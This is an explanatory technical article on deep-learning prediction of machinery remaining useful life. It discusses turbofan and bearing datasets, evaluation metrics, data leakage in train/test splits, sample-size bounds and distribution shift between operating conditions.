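# Deep-learning prediction of remaining useful life in machinery: validation, transfer between operating conditions, and the limits of unsupervised adaptation

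## Remaining-useful-life prediction and the data it is learned from

Remaining useful life (RUL) is the time a machine has left before it no longer performs its function. Engineers count it in hours or in operating cycles; for an aircraft engine, one cycle is one flight. Predicting RUL is the main task of prognostics, the branch of maintenance engineering that forecasts failures, whereas diagnostics identifies existing faults. Some prognostic methods use physical laws for how cracks and wear grow. In others, a neural network trains on the sensor histories of machines that ran until they failed, then estimates how long other machines will last. This data-driven approach requires little knowledge of the physics, and its use has grown quickly since 2008, when NASA released simulated engine failures for a public contest. However, a network that predicts well for one group of engines or bearings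 can make large errors on machines that fly other routes, carry other loads or wear differently, and failure records are usually unavailable for those machines.

### One engine and its record

A machine that fails at time $T$ has a remaining useful life (RUL) of $T - t$ at any earlier time $t$, so its true RUL can be known only after it fails. For example, a turbofan engine that fails on its 200th flight has an RUL of 50 flight cycles after flight 150 and one cycle after flight 199.

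The engine is a *unit*, meaning one machine or component. Its sensor history from the first flight to the 200th is a *run-to-failure record*. If the airline had removed the engine for overhaul after flight 150, the history would stop there and be a *censored record*. We would know that the engine lasted at least 150 flights but not that it had 50 left, so we would have no RUL to train on. A *health indicator* is a quantity computed from sensor data that tracks how worn a unit is. For the engine, one candidate is its exhaust gas temperature at a fixed altitude, speed and throttle setting, compared with a new engine's.

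Engineers choose a limit beyond which a machine no longer counts as fit for its job, and its remaining useful life (RUL) is the time until it crosses that limit. Failure in this sense rarely means that the machine breaks apart.

Operators use the predicted remaining useful life to decide when to take a machine out of service. Eker, Camci and Jennions (2012), in *Major Challenges in Prognostics*, point out that preparing for a repair often takes longer than the repair. After an unforeseen fault, the machine may stand idle until parts and a crew arrive. A forecast lets the operator arrange them while the machine is still running, so it stops only for the repair itself. The operator can also hold fewer spare parts and use components closer to the end of their lives.

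Overestimating an engine's remaining life is more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose the airline has a hangar slot in 40 flights' time. If the predictor gives 20 flights when 50 remain, the airline brings the overhaul forward and loses some of the engine's useful life. If it gives 50 when 20 remain, the airline waits for the slot and the engine fails in use. The scoring rule of the 2008 contest therefore penalised overestimates more heavily than underestimates of the same size, as Ramasso and Saxena (2014) recount in *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets*.

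### From sensor channels to a prediction

*Remaining Useful Lifetime Prediction via Deep Domain Adaptation* (de Oliveira da Costa, Akçay and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical predictor. For each flight, it takes 21 sensor readings, such as temperatures, pressures and shaft speeds, and three settings that describe altitude, speed and throttle. It first scales each of these 24 channels to between 0 and 1 by subtracting the channel's smallest value in the data set and dividing by its range.

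The program then uses a sliding time window to cut each record into overlapping stretches of 30 flights. One flight's readings are noisy and at best show how worn the engine is, while 30 in a row also show the trend. For the example engine, the first window covers flights 1 to 30 and is paired with the RUL at flight 31, the second covers flights 2 to 31 and is paired with the RUL at flight 32, and so on up to the last flight. This gives 170 training examples, each a grid of 24 by 30 numbers with one RUL value as its target.

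Those 170 examples provide much less evidence than 170 independent ones would, because neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 flights and all the windows come from the same engine. Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction*, therefore treat each run-to-failure record as one draw from the fleet, so a hundred engines give a hundred observations regardless of how many windows each record yields.

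The window then enters a neural network. De Oliveira da Costa and colleagues used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network, which steps through the window one flight at a time and carries a memory forward. The memory at step $t$ is a list of numbers, the cell state $C_t$. Three gates control it, each a set of values between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current readings and from its own previous output:

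$$C_t = f_t \otimes C_{t-1} + i_t \otimes \tilde{C}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \otimes \tanh(C_t)$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $\tilde{C}_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory goes into the output $h_t$. Simpler recurrent networks without gates train poorly on long sequences because the gradient shrinks as it passes back through many steps. A few ordinary layers at the end turn the LSTM's output into one number, the predicted RUL.

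Training adjusts the weights until the predictions on labelled windows are close to the true values. De Oliveira da Costa and colleagues got their best results by minimising the mean absolute error. They held back a tenth of the training data and stopped after 20 passes through the rest without improvement.

A convolutional network slides small filters along the time axis. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as a pressure that falls over several flights, and later layers combine the responses. The network trains faster than an LSTM because it has no memory to update step by step. On the turbofan data the two have performed similarly, though some comparisons favour LSTMs.

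Newer work has mostly replaced the middle of this pipeline and kept the two ends. Le and Nguyen describe a move from recurrent and convolutional networks to transformers, which weigh all the time steps in a window against one another at once. They also mention pretrained "foundation" models and Bayesian networks, which attach a measure of uncertainty to each prediction. Other work builds a known law of wear into the network so that it can learn from fewer failures. LSTMs are still in use. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) uses them to detect the start of a fault, in a network that learns to reproduce its own input. These models are small for deep learning. In Le and Nguyen's worked examples, an LSTM has about 5,000 weights, a convolutional network 10,000 and a transformer 50,000. That is still a lot to fit to a hundred engines, and Le and Nguyen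 complain that surveys keep adding architectures while nobody can tell when a given one has enough data.

### The cap on early life

On its tenth flight the example engine has 190 flights left. Another engine, also on its tenth flight, may have only 130 left and give practically the same readings, because neither has yet developed a fault. Training a network to predict 190 for one and 130 for the other pushes it towards fitting noise.

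The usual remedy is to replace the label $T - t$ with the smaller of $T - t$ and a fixed cap, most often 125 cycles on the turbofan benchmark. For the example engine, the label stays at 125 up to flight 75 and then falls by one per flight until it reaches zero.

Capping the remaining-useful-life target goes back to the 2008 contest. Felix Heimes, whose recurrent network was among the three winning entries, noticed that the engines went through a steady phase, a knee, accelerating wear and then failure, and he set the maximum at 130. De Oliveira da Costa and colleagues chose 125 to make their results comparable with earlier ones. The cap is a convention, not a value measured on an engine, and the same paper notes that the choice of cap affects measured performance.

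Ramasso and Saxena report that another winning team capped its RUL estimates to lower the risk of a penalty for late predictions. The organisers had deliberately changed the spread of RUL values in the final validation data, partly to catch methods that relied on such caps. When a model's estimates are capped at 125, an output near 125 means that the engine looks healthy, and maintenance planners should never treat it as a forecast of 125 flights when scheduling work.

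### What the public data sets hold

Researchers have trained most published predictors on a handful of public data sets, the best known of which is C-MAPSS. It is named after NASA's Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation, a program that simulates a large turbofan. Saxena, Goebel and colleagues (2008), in *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, used the program to simulate engines wearing out. Each engine started with a random amount of wear. They then imposed an exponential loss of airflow and efficiency, at a rate drawn at random below an upper limit, until the engine's health index reached zero. The index is the smallest of several operating margins, so an engine fails as soon as any one margin runs out.

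The result is four sets of records. In the table, "HPC" is the high-pressure compressor, the last compression stage before the burner.

| Set | Training engines | Test engines | Operating conditions | Fault modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 100 | 100 | 1 (sea level) | 1 (HPC) |
| FD002 | 260 | 259 | 6 | 1 (HPC) |
| FD003 | 100 | 100 | 1 (sea level) | 2 (HPC, fan) |
| FD004 | 249 | 248 | 6 | 2 (HPC, fan) |

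(NASA's catalogue page, *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data*, lists the two engine counts for FD004 the other way round. The table follows de Oliveira da Costa and colleagues and Ramasso and Saxena.) The six conditions are combinations of altitude, speed and throttle setting. Training records run to failure. Test records stop before failure, and a separate file gives the true RUL at the point where each stops.

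Of the forty publications that Ramasso and Saxena reviewed, 55% used FD001, the easiest of the four datasets, with a single operating condition and a single fault.

The fullest account of what C-MAPSS leaves out is in the paper that introduced its successor, *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions for Prognostics and Diagnostics* (Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021). It notes that the flight conditions in C-MAPSS are only six snapshots of cruise, and that when a fault begins is unrelated to how the engine flew before. Early readings therefore contain no sign of when a fault will begin, and only its course after onset can be predicted. This makes the 125-cycle cap easier to justify on C-MAPSS than it might be on a real fleet.

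Their successor set, N-CMAPSS, comes from running the same simulator through whole flights, with climb, cruise and descent, under conditions recorded on board a commercial jet. Each engine flies only short, only medium or only long flights. Wear now depends on use, and a component's fault begins once the total energy it has absorbed passes a threshold that varies from unit to unit. In one of the sets, the fault began at flight 19 in an engine on long flights, flight 24 in one on medium flights and flight 36 in one on short flights.

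The paper describes eight sets covering 128 engines and seven failure modes, whereas *Fault Prognosis of Turbofan Engines* (2023) reports 90 engines and 6,825 flights, about 75 flights per engine. Unlike C-MAPSS, the files include the hidden wear parameters, so researchers can check what a network has learned.

N-CMAPSS remains a simulation, and some of its simplifications matter for anyone hoping to carry a model over to real engines:

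- The engines age far too fast. They last for tens of flights, where Arias Chao and colleagues put a full service life at thousands of cycles.
- The simulation has no explicit maintenance between flights. Random noise in the wear process stands in for it.
- The sensor noise is artificial, because the team had no real data from which to estimate it.
- The only faults are those that show up as lost airflow or efficiency, and there are no vibration or oil-debris sensors.
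- An engine reaches its end of life when its health index hits zero or when it passes 100 flights. An engine that the second rule stops gets a failure time that its wear did not produce.

Bearing datasets come from real hardware but cover far fewer units. Nectoux, Gouriveau and colleagues (2012) built the test rig PRONOSTIA to wear out rolling bearings quickly under loads and speeds that operators can control and vary during a test. They chose bearings because most failures of rotating machines involve them. The XJTU-SY dataset comes from Yaguo Lei's group at Xi'an Jiaotong University and a company partner, Changxing Sumyoung Technology. According to the summary of *XJTU-SY滚动轴承加速寿命试验数据集解读* (a Chinese-language guide to the data), it contains vibration signals from 15 bearings run to failure under three operating conditions, and the tests took two years.

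The bearing tests cover an average of five bearings per condition. Eker and colleagues took around ten failures as the minimum for effective data-driven modelling, and although that is a rule of thumb from the data sets of the time, five is still very few. The tests are also accelerated, so damage that would take months or years in a factory develops in a short time, without the dirt, repairs and irregular duty of a working machine. Bearing signals differ from engine signals, because vibration changes quickly and needs a high sampling rate, while an engine's temperatures and pressures drift slowly over many flights.

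### Source, target and the missing failures

The network trains on *source* machines, whose failure times are known, and predicts the remaining life of *target* machines. In the simplest benchmark, FD001, it trains on 100 engines and predicts for 100 others from the same simulator under the same settings. De Oliveira da Costa and colleagues made the task harder by using each of the four C-MAPSS sets in turn as the source and each of the other three as the target, which gives twelve source–target pairs.

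Their motivating case came from an industrial partner that makes medical imaging systems and collects data from many sites. The machines do similar work, but their logs differ because of version updates, faulty sensors, later installation dates and differences in use. A model fitted to one group of machines does not transfer directly to another, and retraining means waiting for enough of the new machines to fail.

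That wait can be very long, because operators service machines before they fail. An airline that replaces parts on a fixed timetable gathers years of sensor data but records almost no failures, and better maintenance leaves it with even fewer labels. *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (Wang, Ragab and colleagues, 2025) gives safety and cost as the reasons engines rarely run until they fail completely. Running them to failure on purpose is hardly an alternative, since Le and Nguyen put the price of accelerated life tests for turbofans in the millions of dollars. Failure records that do exist often stay private, and Arias Chao and colleagues note that legal implications make manufacturers and operators reluctant to share them. Ramasso and Saxena add that many machines in service lack the right sensors.

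What a target fleet usually has, then, is a large stock of censored records.

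## What a test on failed machines can show about prediction error

Measuring a predictor's error requires machines that failed and that the network never trained on. Censored records, which end before the machine fails, are little help. Engineers cut off each failed machine's record at some point before the failure, use the network to predict the remaining life from the data up to that point, and compare the prediction with the true remaining life. The main difficulties are keeping the test machines separate from the training machines and having enough of them.

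### Adding up the errors

Write $d_i$ for the predicted RUL of unit $i$ minus its true RUL, so that a positive $d_i$ is an overestimate. The usual summary over $n$ units is the root mean square error (RMSE):

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}$$

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) has the same units as the RUL, cycles or hours. Because it squares the errors, one error of 40 cycles counts as much as four errors of 20. It ignores the sign, so an engine that fails 20 cycles before the predicted time adds the same amount as one that fails 20 cycles after it.

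The NASA score, which Saxena and colleagues proposed along with the turbofan data, treats the two cases differently. Each unit adds

$$s_i = \begin{cases} e^{-d_i/13} - 1 & \text{if } d_i < 0 \\ e^{d_i/10} - 1 & \text{if } d_i \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

and the score is the sum over all units, with zero as the best possible value. A 20-cycle overestimate costs $e^{2} - 1 = 6.4$, while a 20-cycle underestimate costs $e^{20/13} - 1 = 3.7$. At 50 cycles the costs are 147 and 46.

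The exponential makes the score very sensitive to the engine with the worst prediction. If a network overestimates the remaining life of all 100 engines in a test by 10 cycles, the RMSE is 10 and the score is 172. If it is exactly right on 99 engines and 100 cycles too high on the last, the RMSE is still 10, but the score is 22,025. The score is a sum, so it also grows with the number of test engines. FD002 has 259 test engines and FD001 has 100, so FD002 would give about 2.6 times the score even if the errors per engine were identical.

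RMSE values from different papers are often not comparable either. *CruiseBench* (2026), a benchmark built on N-CMAPSS, varies the rule that sets the cap on early-life RUL and finds that a stricter cap gives a smaller RMSE, because the cap changes both the target and its scale. It recommends that researchers include the cap in the benchmark's name and keep results under different caps separate.

### Predictions that come early enough

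Each C-MAPSS test engine has only one true RUL to check against, so an RMSE over FD001 combines one error from each of 100 engines, some a few flights from failure and others a hundred flights away. An airline booking a hangar slot needs to know how long before failure the forecast becomes accurate enough to act on, which this RMSE doesn't show.

In *Metrics for Offline Evaluation of Prognostic Performance*, Saxena, Celaya and colleagues describe measures they developed at NASA for evaluating predictions of remaining life. They complain that researchers had mostly borrowed accuracy and precision measures from diagnostics, which makes it hard to choose between algorithms, especially for safety-critical uses. Their own measures follow the predictions for a unit as it approaches failure.

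The *prognostic horizon* is the time from the first prediction within a fixed tolerance to the failure. Suppose the tolerance is 20 flights either way for the engine that fails on flight 200. If the network's prediction is 25 flights off at flight 100 and first comes within 20 at flight 120, the horizon is 80 flights, which is long enough to use a hangar slot 40 flights away.

*Alpha-lambda accuracy* checks whether a prediction made at a chosen moment falls within a set tolerance. Lambda sets the moment, as a fraction of the time from the first prediction to the failure. Alpha sets the tolerance, as a fraction of the life that remains at that moment, so the allowed error shrinks as the failure approaches. For example, if predictions begin at flight 100, the engine fails at flight 200 and lambda is 0.5, the check falls at flight 150, with 50 flights left. With alpha at 0.2, the network passes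 if it predicts between 40 and 60 flights.

The two measures can disagree, for example when a network always predicts 18 flights too many. It stays within the 20-flight tolerance from flight 100 onward, so its horizon is the full 100 flights. At flight 150 it predicts 68 flights when 50 remain and fails the alpha-lambda check. At flight 190 it predicts 28 flights when 10 remain, and this kind of mistake matters most. For networks that output a range of values, both measures can also require that enough of the predicted probability lies within the tolerance.

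Few researchers use either measure. In *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset*, Ramasso and Saxena found that ten of the forty publications they reviewed reported the NASA score, two the prognostic horizon and two alpha-lambda accuracy. One reason is that both measures require following a unit until it fails, and the C-MAPSS test records stop before then. Researchers who want to use these measures have to hold back some of the complete training records for testing. If they have few records, they can use leave-one-out testing, in which they train on all units but one, test on that one, and repeat until they have tested every unit.

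### One unit, one observation

In a test, as in training, one engine's windows amount to a single observation, so the data should be divided by engine. Suppose engineers instead pool 17,000 windows, 170 from each of a hundred engines, and set aside a random fifth for testing. A test window that ends at flight 100 is nearly identical to the windows that end at flights 99 and 101. Each of those neighbours has a four-in-five chance of being in the training set, so there is a 96% chance that at least one is, with a label at most one cycle away. A network that has only memorised its training windows can therefore do very well on the test but would predict poorly on a new engine.

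Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, measured how large the effect can get. They trained a network on vibration data from a single run-to-failure test in NASA's IMS bearing set to classify each window by stage of life. When they split overlapping windows at random, the network was right 99.9% of the time. They then cut the recording into 44 separate chunks before making any windows, and put each whole chunk on one side of the split. The same network now scored 30%, with a standard deviation of 15 points over five training runs, while guessing among the three stages would give about 33%.

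The 70-point drop in that experiment is good evidence that a near-perfect score can come from a test that measures almost nothing. It doesn't show how much a turbofan RMSE would rise under a proper split, because the experiment concerned classification and used data from only one bearing. Shamim and colleagues themselves attribute the instability under the chunked split to a shortage of data.

Their chunked split is also inadequate for RUL prediction because it can put an engine's early life in the training set and its late life in the test set. On FD001, the published algorithm cuts the records of 100 engines, laid end to end, into 137 chunks by row count. No flight appears in both sets, but the network may still have trained on an engine it is tested on, so the good fit they report on FD001 ($R^2$ of 0.86) is weak evidence about entirely new engines.

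Assigning each machine entirely to training, validation or testing prevents its data from appearing in more than one set. *Liquid Latent State Dynamics for Interpretable Turbofan Degradation Modeling* (2026) splits the C-MAPSS engines this way, with 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. *When Linear RUL Labels Disagree with Vibration Degradation* (2026) uses four of the five XJTU-SY bearings under each operating condition for development and reserves the fifth for the final test. Within the development bearings, that paper still splits windows at random to decide when to stop training, and it calls the resulting validation error optimistic. The final test avoids this problem but includes only three bearings.

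### How the true lifetime gets into the result

Splitting the data by unit prevents only one form of leakage. Information about a test unit's lifetime can also reach the model, or the reported error, through the inputs, the preprocessing or the final calculations.

One route is the clock. Zhang, Prakash and Tang (2026), in *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions*, studied air compressors on airliners in commercial service. They predict the share of life left,

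$$\text{share left} = 1 - \frac{t}{t_{\text{EOL}}},$$

where $t$ is the flight hours since installation and $t_{\text{EOL}}$ is the total at the end of life. If the training units lasted about equally long, a model that receives $t$ as an input can work out the answer by arithmetic and ignore the sensors.

The study's two training compressors lasted about 6,900 and 6,300 hours, a mean of 6,600. A rule that uses no sensor data and predicts remaining life by subtracting the hours flown from 6,600 would be almost exactly right throughout the life of one of the three test compressors, which also lasted about 6,600 hours. On another test compressor, which lasted about 11,300 hours, the rule would be 4,700 hours too low for the first 6,600 hours. On a compressor that lasted 4,000 hours, it would be 2,600 hours too high.

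Operators always know the running time, so using it is legitimate in service, and calling it a leak is a little loose. But it makes the test harder to interpret, because a low error may reflect only that the machines had similar lifetimes. Zhang and colleagues replace the raw hours with sines and cosines of the hours, which removes the straight-line relation. A sine and a cosine of the same angle still fix the time within one period, so a flexible model could recover the running time from them. It would help if researchers reported the error of the rule that uses only running time next to the network's error.

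The known lifespan can also affect the reported error when predictions are converted back to hours. Zhang and colleagues multiply the predicted share of life remaining by the test unit's known total lifespan to get errors in flight hours. They state that they use the lifespan only for evaluation, never for prediction. But an operator cannot do this conversion, because the total lifespan of a running machine is unknown. One of their test compressors lasted 9,665 hours. If the model correctly predicts at the halfway point that half the life remains, multiplying by the true lifespan gives about 4,830 hours and an error of zero. The method's own early estimate of this unit's lifespan was 21% too high. Using that estimate instead gives about 5,850 hours, an overestimate of roughly 1,000 hours that the published error does not include.

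Preprocessing can also leak an engine's lifetime into the model's inputs, though less visibly. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) removes the effect of operating conditions with a regression on each engine's early flights, defined as the first fifth of its life. That is 40 flights for an engine that fails on flight 200 and 26 for one that fails on flight 130, and nobody could know the number while the engine was still flying. The paper discloses this and argues that no information passes between engines, which is correct. The effect is probably small, and using a fixed number of flights would avoid it. Scaling each engine's sensors to between 0 and 1 by their range over its complete record would be much worse, because any channel that climbs steadily with wear would read exactly 1 at failure in every engine.

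*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025), a paper on bearing faults, also describes some general mistakes. Researchers compute the means or ranges for scaling from the whole data set instead of the training part only. They create artificial examples before splitting the data, so variants of test data end up in training. And they evaluate many models on one test set, then report the best.

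Choosing a model by its test score is hard to avoid on a popular benchmark. The organisers of the 2008 contest guarded against this by letting teams upload test-set predictions only once a day, returning only a score, and allowing a single attempt at the final validation set. The true RUL values for FD001 to FD004, however, are public. By 2014, researchers had downloaded the turbofan data more than seven thousand times, according to Ramasso and Saxena. Anyone who tries twenty networks on the same hundred engines and publishes the best has used the test set to choose a model, and some of that network's lead is luck. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* acknowledges the same problem with its sensor rankings, which it describes as "maxima over a large candidate set".

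### How many engines a guarantee would take

Statistical learning theory lets us reason about new engines from the training engines alone. Le and Nguyen proved a theorem of this kind for RUL prediction in July 2026. The theorem limits how much a network's error on its training units can differ from its error on the whole fleet.

They start by averaging a network's squared error over the entire life of one unit. The result is a single number per unit. It lies between 0 and $B^2$, where $B$ is the cap on the RUL. Neighbouring flights of one engine are strongly correlated, but that correlation stays inside the average and does no damage. A sample of $n$ units then gives $n$ independent numbers. Let $\hat{\mathcal R}(h)$ be their mean for a network $h$, and $\mathcal R(h)$ the value that the mean would approach over the whole fleet. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network in the family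 satisfies

$$\left|\mathcal R(h) - \hat{\mathcal R}(h)\right| \le B^2 \sqrt{\frac{2p\,\ln(2en/p) + 2\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $p$ is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of networks is. It is roughly the largest number of cases for which every possible pattern of predictions above and below preset levels can be produced by some network in the family.

The theorem needs few assumptions about physics. Lifetimes must lie between a fixed minimum and maximum, the noise must be finite, and both the labels and the predictions must stay within the cap. The wear curve may change abruptly a finite number of times but may not otherwise be infinitely steep. The demanding assumption is the statistical one that the units are independent draws from one fleet and that the units in service come from the same fleet.

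The formula can be checked against the turbofan benchmark. Le and Nguyen give 320 as the effective complexity of a small LSTM. With 100 engines, a cap of 125 cycles and 95% confidence, so that $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is

$$15{,}625 \times \sqrt{\frac{640 \times \ln(1.70) + 2\ln(80)}{100}} \approx 15{,}625 \times 1.87 \approx 29{,}100$$

The squared error can never exceed $125^2 = 15{,}625$, so neither can the gap, and the bound is uninformative here. It would hold even for a network that had memorised all hundred engines and was as wrong as possible on every other one. By the same formula, the bound falls below 15,625 only at about 2,400 engines. Lowering it to 400, the square of a 20-cycle error, would take about 12 million engines.

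Yet Le and Nguyen also give a figure of about 200 engines for an RMSE of 20 cycles. It comes from a different formula, in which they keep the general shape of the theory and fit the constant to data:

$$\text{RMSE} \approx \alpha_0 B \sqrt{\frac{p}{n}}$$

To find $\alpha_0$, they took a published LSTM that reached an RMSE of 16.2 on FD001 after training on 100 engines. They relaxed the target RMSE to 20 and assumed that reaching it would take 200 engines, which gives $\alpha_0 = 0.126$. Putting this value back into the formula returns 198 engines. This is close to 200 because $\alpha_0$ was calculated from that number, so the match doesn't confirm the estimate.

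The fitted formula has other weak points. It assumes that error falls with the square root of the number of units, which Le and Nguyen's analysis supports for batteries and bearings but, as they acknowledge, not for turbofans. The complexity value of 320 is for a network with 5,120 weights in two layers, but their general expression for complexity, weights times layers times the logarithm of the weights, would give about 87,000 for that network before any constant factor.

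The formula can also underestimate error, which is the more dangerous mistake. For a simple recurrent network with complexity 48, it predicts an RMSE of about 11 on 100 engines, but the published result is 23.8. Le and Nguyen attribute the gap to the network being too simple for the task, which the formula does not account for. On batteries the formula overestimates, predicting an error of 572 cycles when the observed error was about 73. An engineer might use it for a first guess at a test budget, but it should not be used to argue that a predictor is accurate enough.

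A held-out test gives a tighter bound with the same number of engines because the engineers fix the network before they look at the test units, so the network's complexity doesn't affect the bound. For 100 test engines, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of bounded numbers, limits the gap between the measured mean squared error and that of the fleet to about 2,120 at 95% confidence. If the measured RMSE is 16 cycles, this gives a loose upper limit of about 49 cycles on the RMSE over the fleet.

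### Counting dangerous overestimates

For safety, the average error matters less than how often the network makes a dangerous overestimate. Engineers have to define a dangerous overestimate before the test. For example, a unit might fail if the network ever overestimates its remaining life by more than 20 flights. Each unit then counts once, as a pass or a fail.

Suppose every unit passes. If the true rate of dangerous overestimates is $q$, the chance that $n$ independent units all pass is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $q$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

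$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Units tested, all passed | 95% upper limit on the rate | Comparable test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | one held-out bearing per condition in XJTU-SY |
| 18 | 15.3% | the complete compressor records of Zhang and colleagues |
| 100 | 3.0% | the FD001 test engines |
| 707 | 0.42% | all four C-MAPSS test sets together |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | none of the public sets |

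The limit is the highest rate that the test does not rule out. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test does not establish that. Showing that fewer than one unit in a thousand gets a dangerous overestimate requires about 3,000 failed machines with no dangerous overestimates among them. A single dangerous overestimate among 100 units raises the limit from 3.0% to 4.7%, and if one is allowed, showing a rate below one in a thousand requires about 4,700 units.

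Counting windows here would give a meaningless result. If 17,000 windows contained no bad predictions, the rate of bad predictions would seem to be below one in 5,700, even though the windows came from only 100 engines.

The table takes only the number of compressors from Zhang and colleagues, whose units did not all pass such a test. In their leave-one-out trial, the best method had a mean error of 412 flight hours. Half of the 18 units had mean errors under 200 hours, while four had mean errors between 877 and 1,283. Multiplying by the true lifespan already reduced these errors. The records also end at planned removals, so the "true" RUL is the time until mechanics took the compressor out, which may be well before it would have failed. Leave-one-out testing also trains 18 slightly different models, none of which is the one an airline would install.

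These limits all assume that new units resemble the tested ones. A perfect result on the FD001 test engines would put the rate below 3% for further engines from the same simulator, with the same fault, at sea level, but would give no limit for an engine on another route or with a worn fan. Le and Nguyen call the equivalent assumption in their theorem the most consequential limitation for use in the field. For the compressors, one model trained on two units from a single aircraft had a mean error of 128 hours on a unit from another aircraft that sat in a matching position and lasted about as long as the training pair. On a unit that differed in both aircraft and position and lasted about 70% longer, the mean error was 1,952 hours. Testing a hundred more compressors like the first test unit would have tightened the limit for that kind of compressor but would not have revealed the second error.

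## How sensor data differ between machines and operating conditions

The compressor with the 1,952-hour error differed from the training pair in both position and lifetime. Engineers can often correct for a new position with sensor data alone, because it mostly changes the sensor readings. A longer life is harder to correct for because it changes how much time is left at a given reading, and nobody knows the lifetime until the unit comes off the aircraft.

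### Covariate, conditional and label shift

Let $x$ be a window of sensor readings and $y$ the RUL that belongs to it. Source machines produce such pairs with a joint distribution $p_S(x,y)$, and target machines with $p_T(x,y)$. Any difference between the two is a *distribution shift*. A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

Under *covariate shift*, some readings become more or less common, but the distribution of RUL for a given reading stays the same, so $p_S(x) \neq p_T(x)$ while $p_S(y \mid x) = p_T(y \mid x)$. Suppose hot weather raises an engine's exhaust temperature without speeding up its wear, and the network also receives the outside air temperature. If the network is trained on data from an airline in a cold country, an airline in a hot country will record many more windows that combine hot air with hot exhaust,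 but each such window corresponds to the same RUL in both places.

*Conditional shift* means that $p_S(y \mid x) \neq p_T(y \mid x)$. A bearing with a given vibration level may have 200 hours left under a light load and 50 under a heavy one. A network that receives only the vibration signal and was trained only on lightly loaded bearings will predict 200 hours under either load.

*Label shift* is a difference in the distribution of RUL values between source and target, $p_S(y) \neq p_T(y)$. The strict definition also requires that machines with the same RUL have the same distribution of sensor readings in both, $p_S(x \mid y) = p_T(x \mid y)$. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) gives the example of a new maintenance policy that causes fewer faults.

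Label shift also changes the best prediction for a given sensor reading. Suppose half the windows in the source data come from bearings with 20 hours left and half from bearings with 60. Strong vibration occurs in 60% of the 20-hour windows and 30% of the 60-hour windows. Two-thirds of the strong-vibration windows then come from bearings with 20 hours left, and the mean RUL for strong-vibration windows is 33 hours. Another plant has the same vibration rates but replaces bearings early, so only a tenth of its windows come from bearings with 20 hours left. These bearings then account for only 18% of its strong-vibration windows, and the mean RUL for those windows is 53 hours.

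The plant's sensor data are not enough to determine which figure is right. Strong vibration occurs in 33% of the plant's windows, compared with 45% in the source data, but covariate shift would explain the drop just as well, and 33 hours would then still be the best prediction. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) makes the same point about classification, where label shift cannot be distinguished from covariate shift using data alone, without further assumptions.

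The direction of cause and effect helps to show which kind of shift is plausible. A chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* illustrates covariate shift with a smoking ban, which changes how many people smoke but not the lung cancer risk of a person with given habits, because smoking causes the disease. In machines, the direction is mostly reversed, because wear causes the readings and the machine's duty affects both. A change in wear or duty therefore usually alters $p(y \mid x)$, the distribution of remaining life given the readings, so a model that was accurate before the change may no longer be.

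In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found researchers using the same name for different things, including a definition of covariate shift under which $p(y \mid x)$ changes. They reserve "concept shift" for cases where only the conditional relation changes. They describe cases where the marginal distribution changes too as "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve", and thought them rarer than the others. But such cases seem common in machinery. *Remaining Useful Life Estimation Using Functional Data Analysis* (2019) notes that operating conditions affect both the sensor readings and the RUL, even in the simulated turbofan data.

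Target readings may also lie outside the training data, where $p_S(x)$ is zero. The network still predicts an RUL for these readings, although the source data don't show how the two are related there. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the output of a simple network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, soon follows a straight line outside the training range. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) adds the other common case, a network whose units saturate, so that its output levels off at a constant. In both cases the prediction depends on the function the network learned near the edge of the data, and no data from failed machines confirm it.

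### Readings, wear rate and failure limit

A simple model helps to locate the cause of a shift. Let $w$ be the wear, for example the depth of material lost from a surface, and let a sensor respond to it in a straight line:

$$x = a_c + g_c\,w, \qquad \text{RUL} = \frac{w_{\text{fail}} - w}{r}$$

The offset $a_c$ and the sensitivity $g_c$ depend on the operating condition $c$ and affect the sensor signal, but not how long the machine lasts. The wear per flight $r$ and the failure limit $w_{\text{fail}}$ determine how long it lasts, but may have no effect on an individual reading. For example, a machine with 1.5 mm of wear, a limit of 2 mm and a rate of 0.01 mm per flight has 50 flights left. At half that rate it has 100, and at the original rate with a limit of 3 mm it has 150, but the reading is the same in all three cases.

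A change in operating condition usually affects both a machine's sensor signal and its rate of wear. *Remaining useful life prediction of machinery under time-varying operating conditions* (Li, Gebraeel and colleagues, 2019) models these effects in separate equations. One describes how hidden wear grows, at a rate that depends on speed and load. The other links wear to the sensor reading and accounts for the jump in the signal when speed or load changes. This separation avoids false alarms, because a jump after a load change is not evidence of damage. Li and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on accelerated bearing tests.

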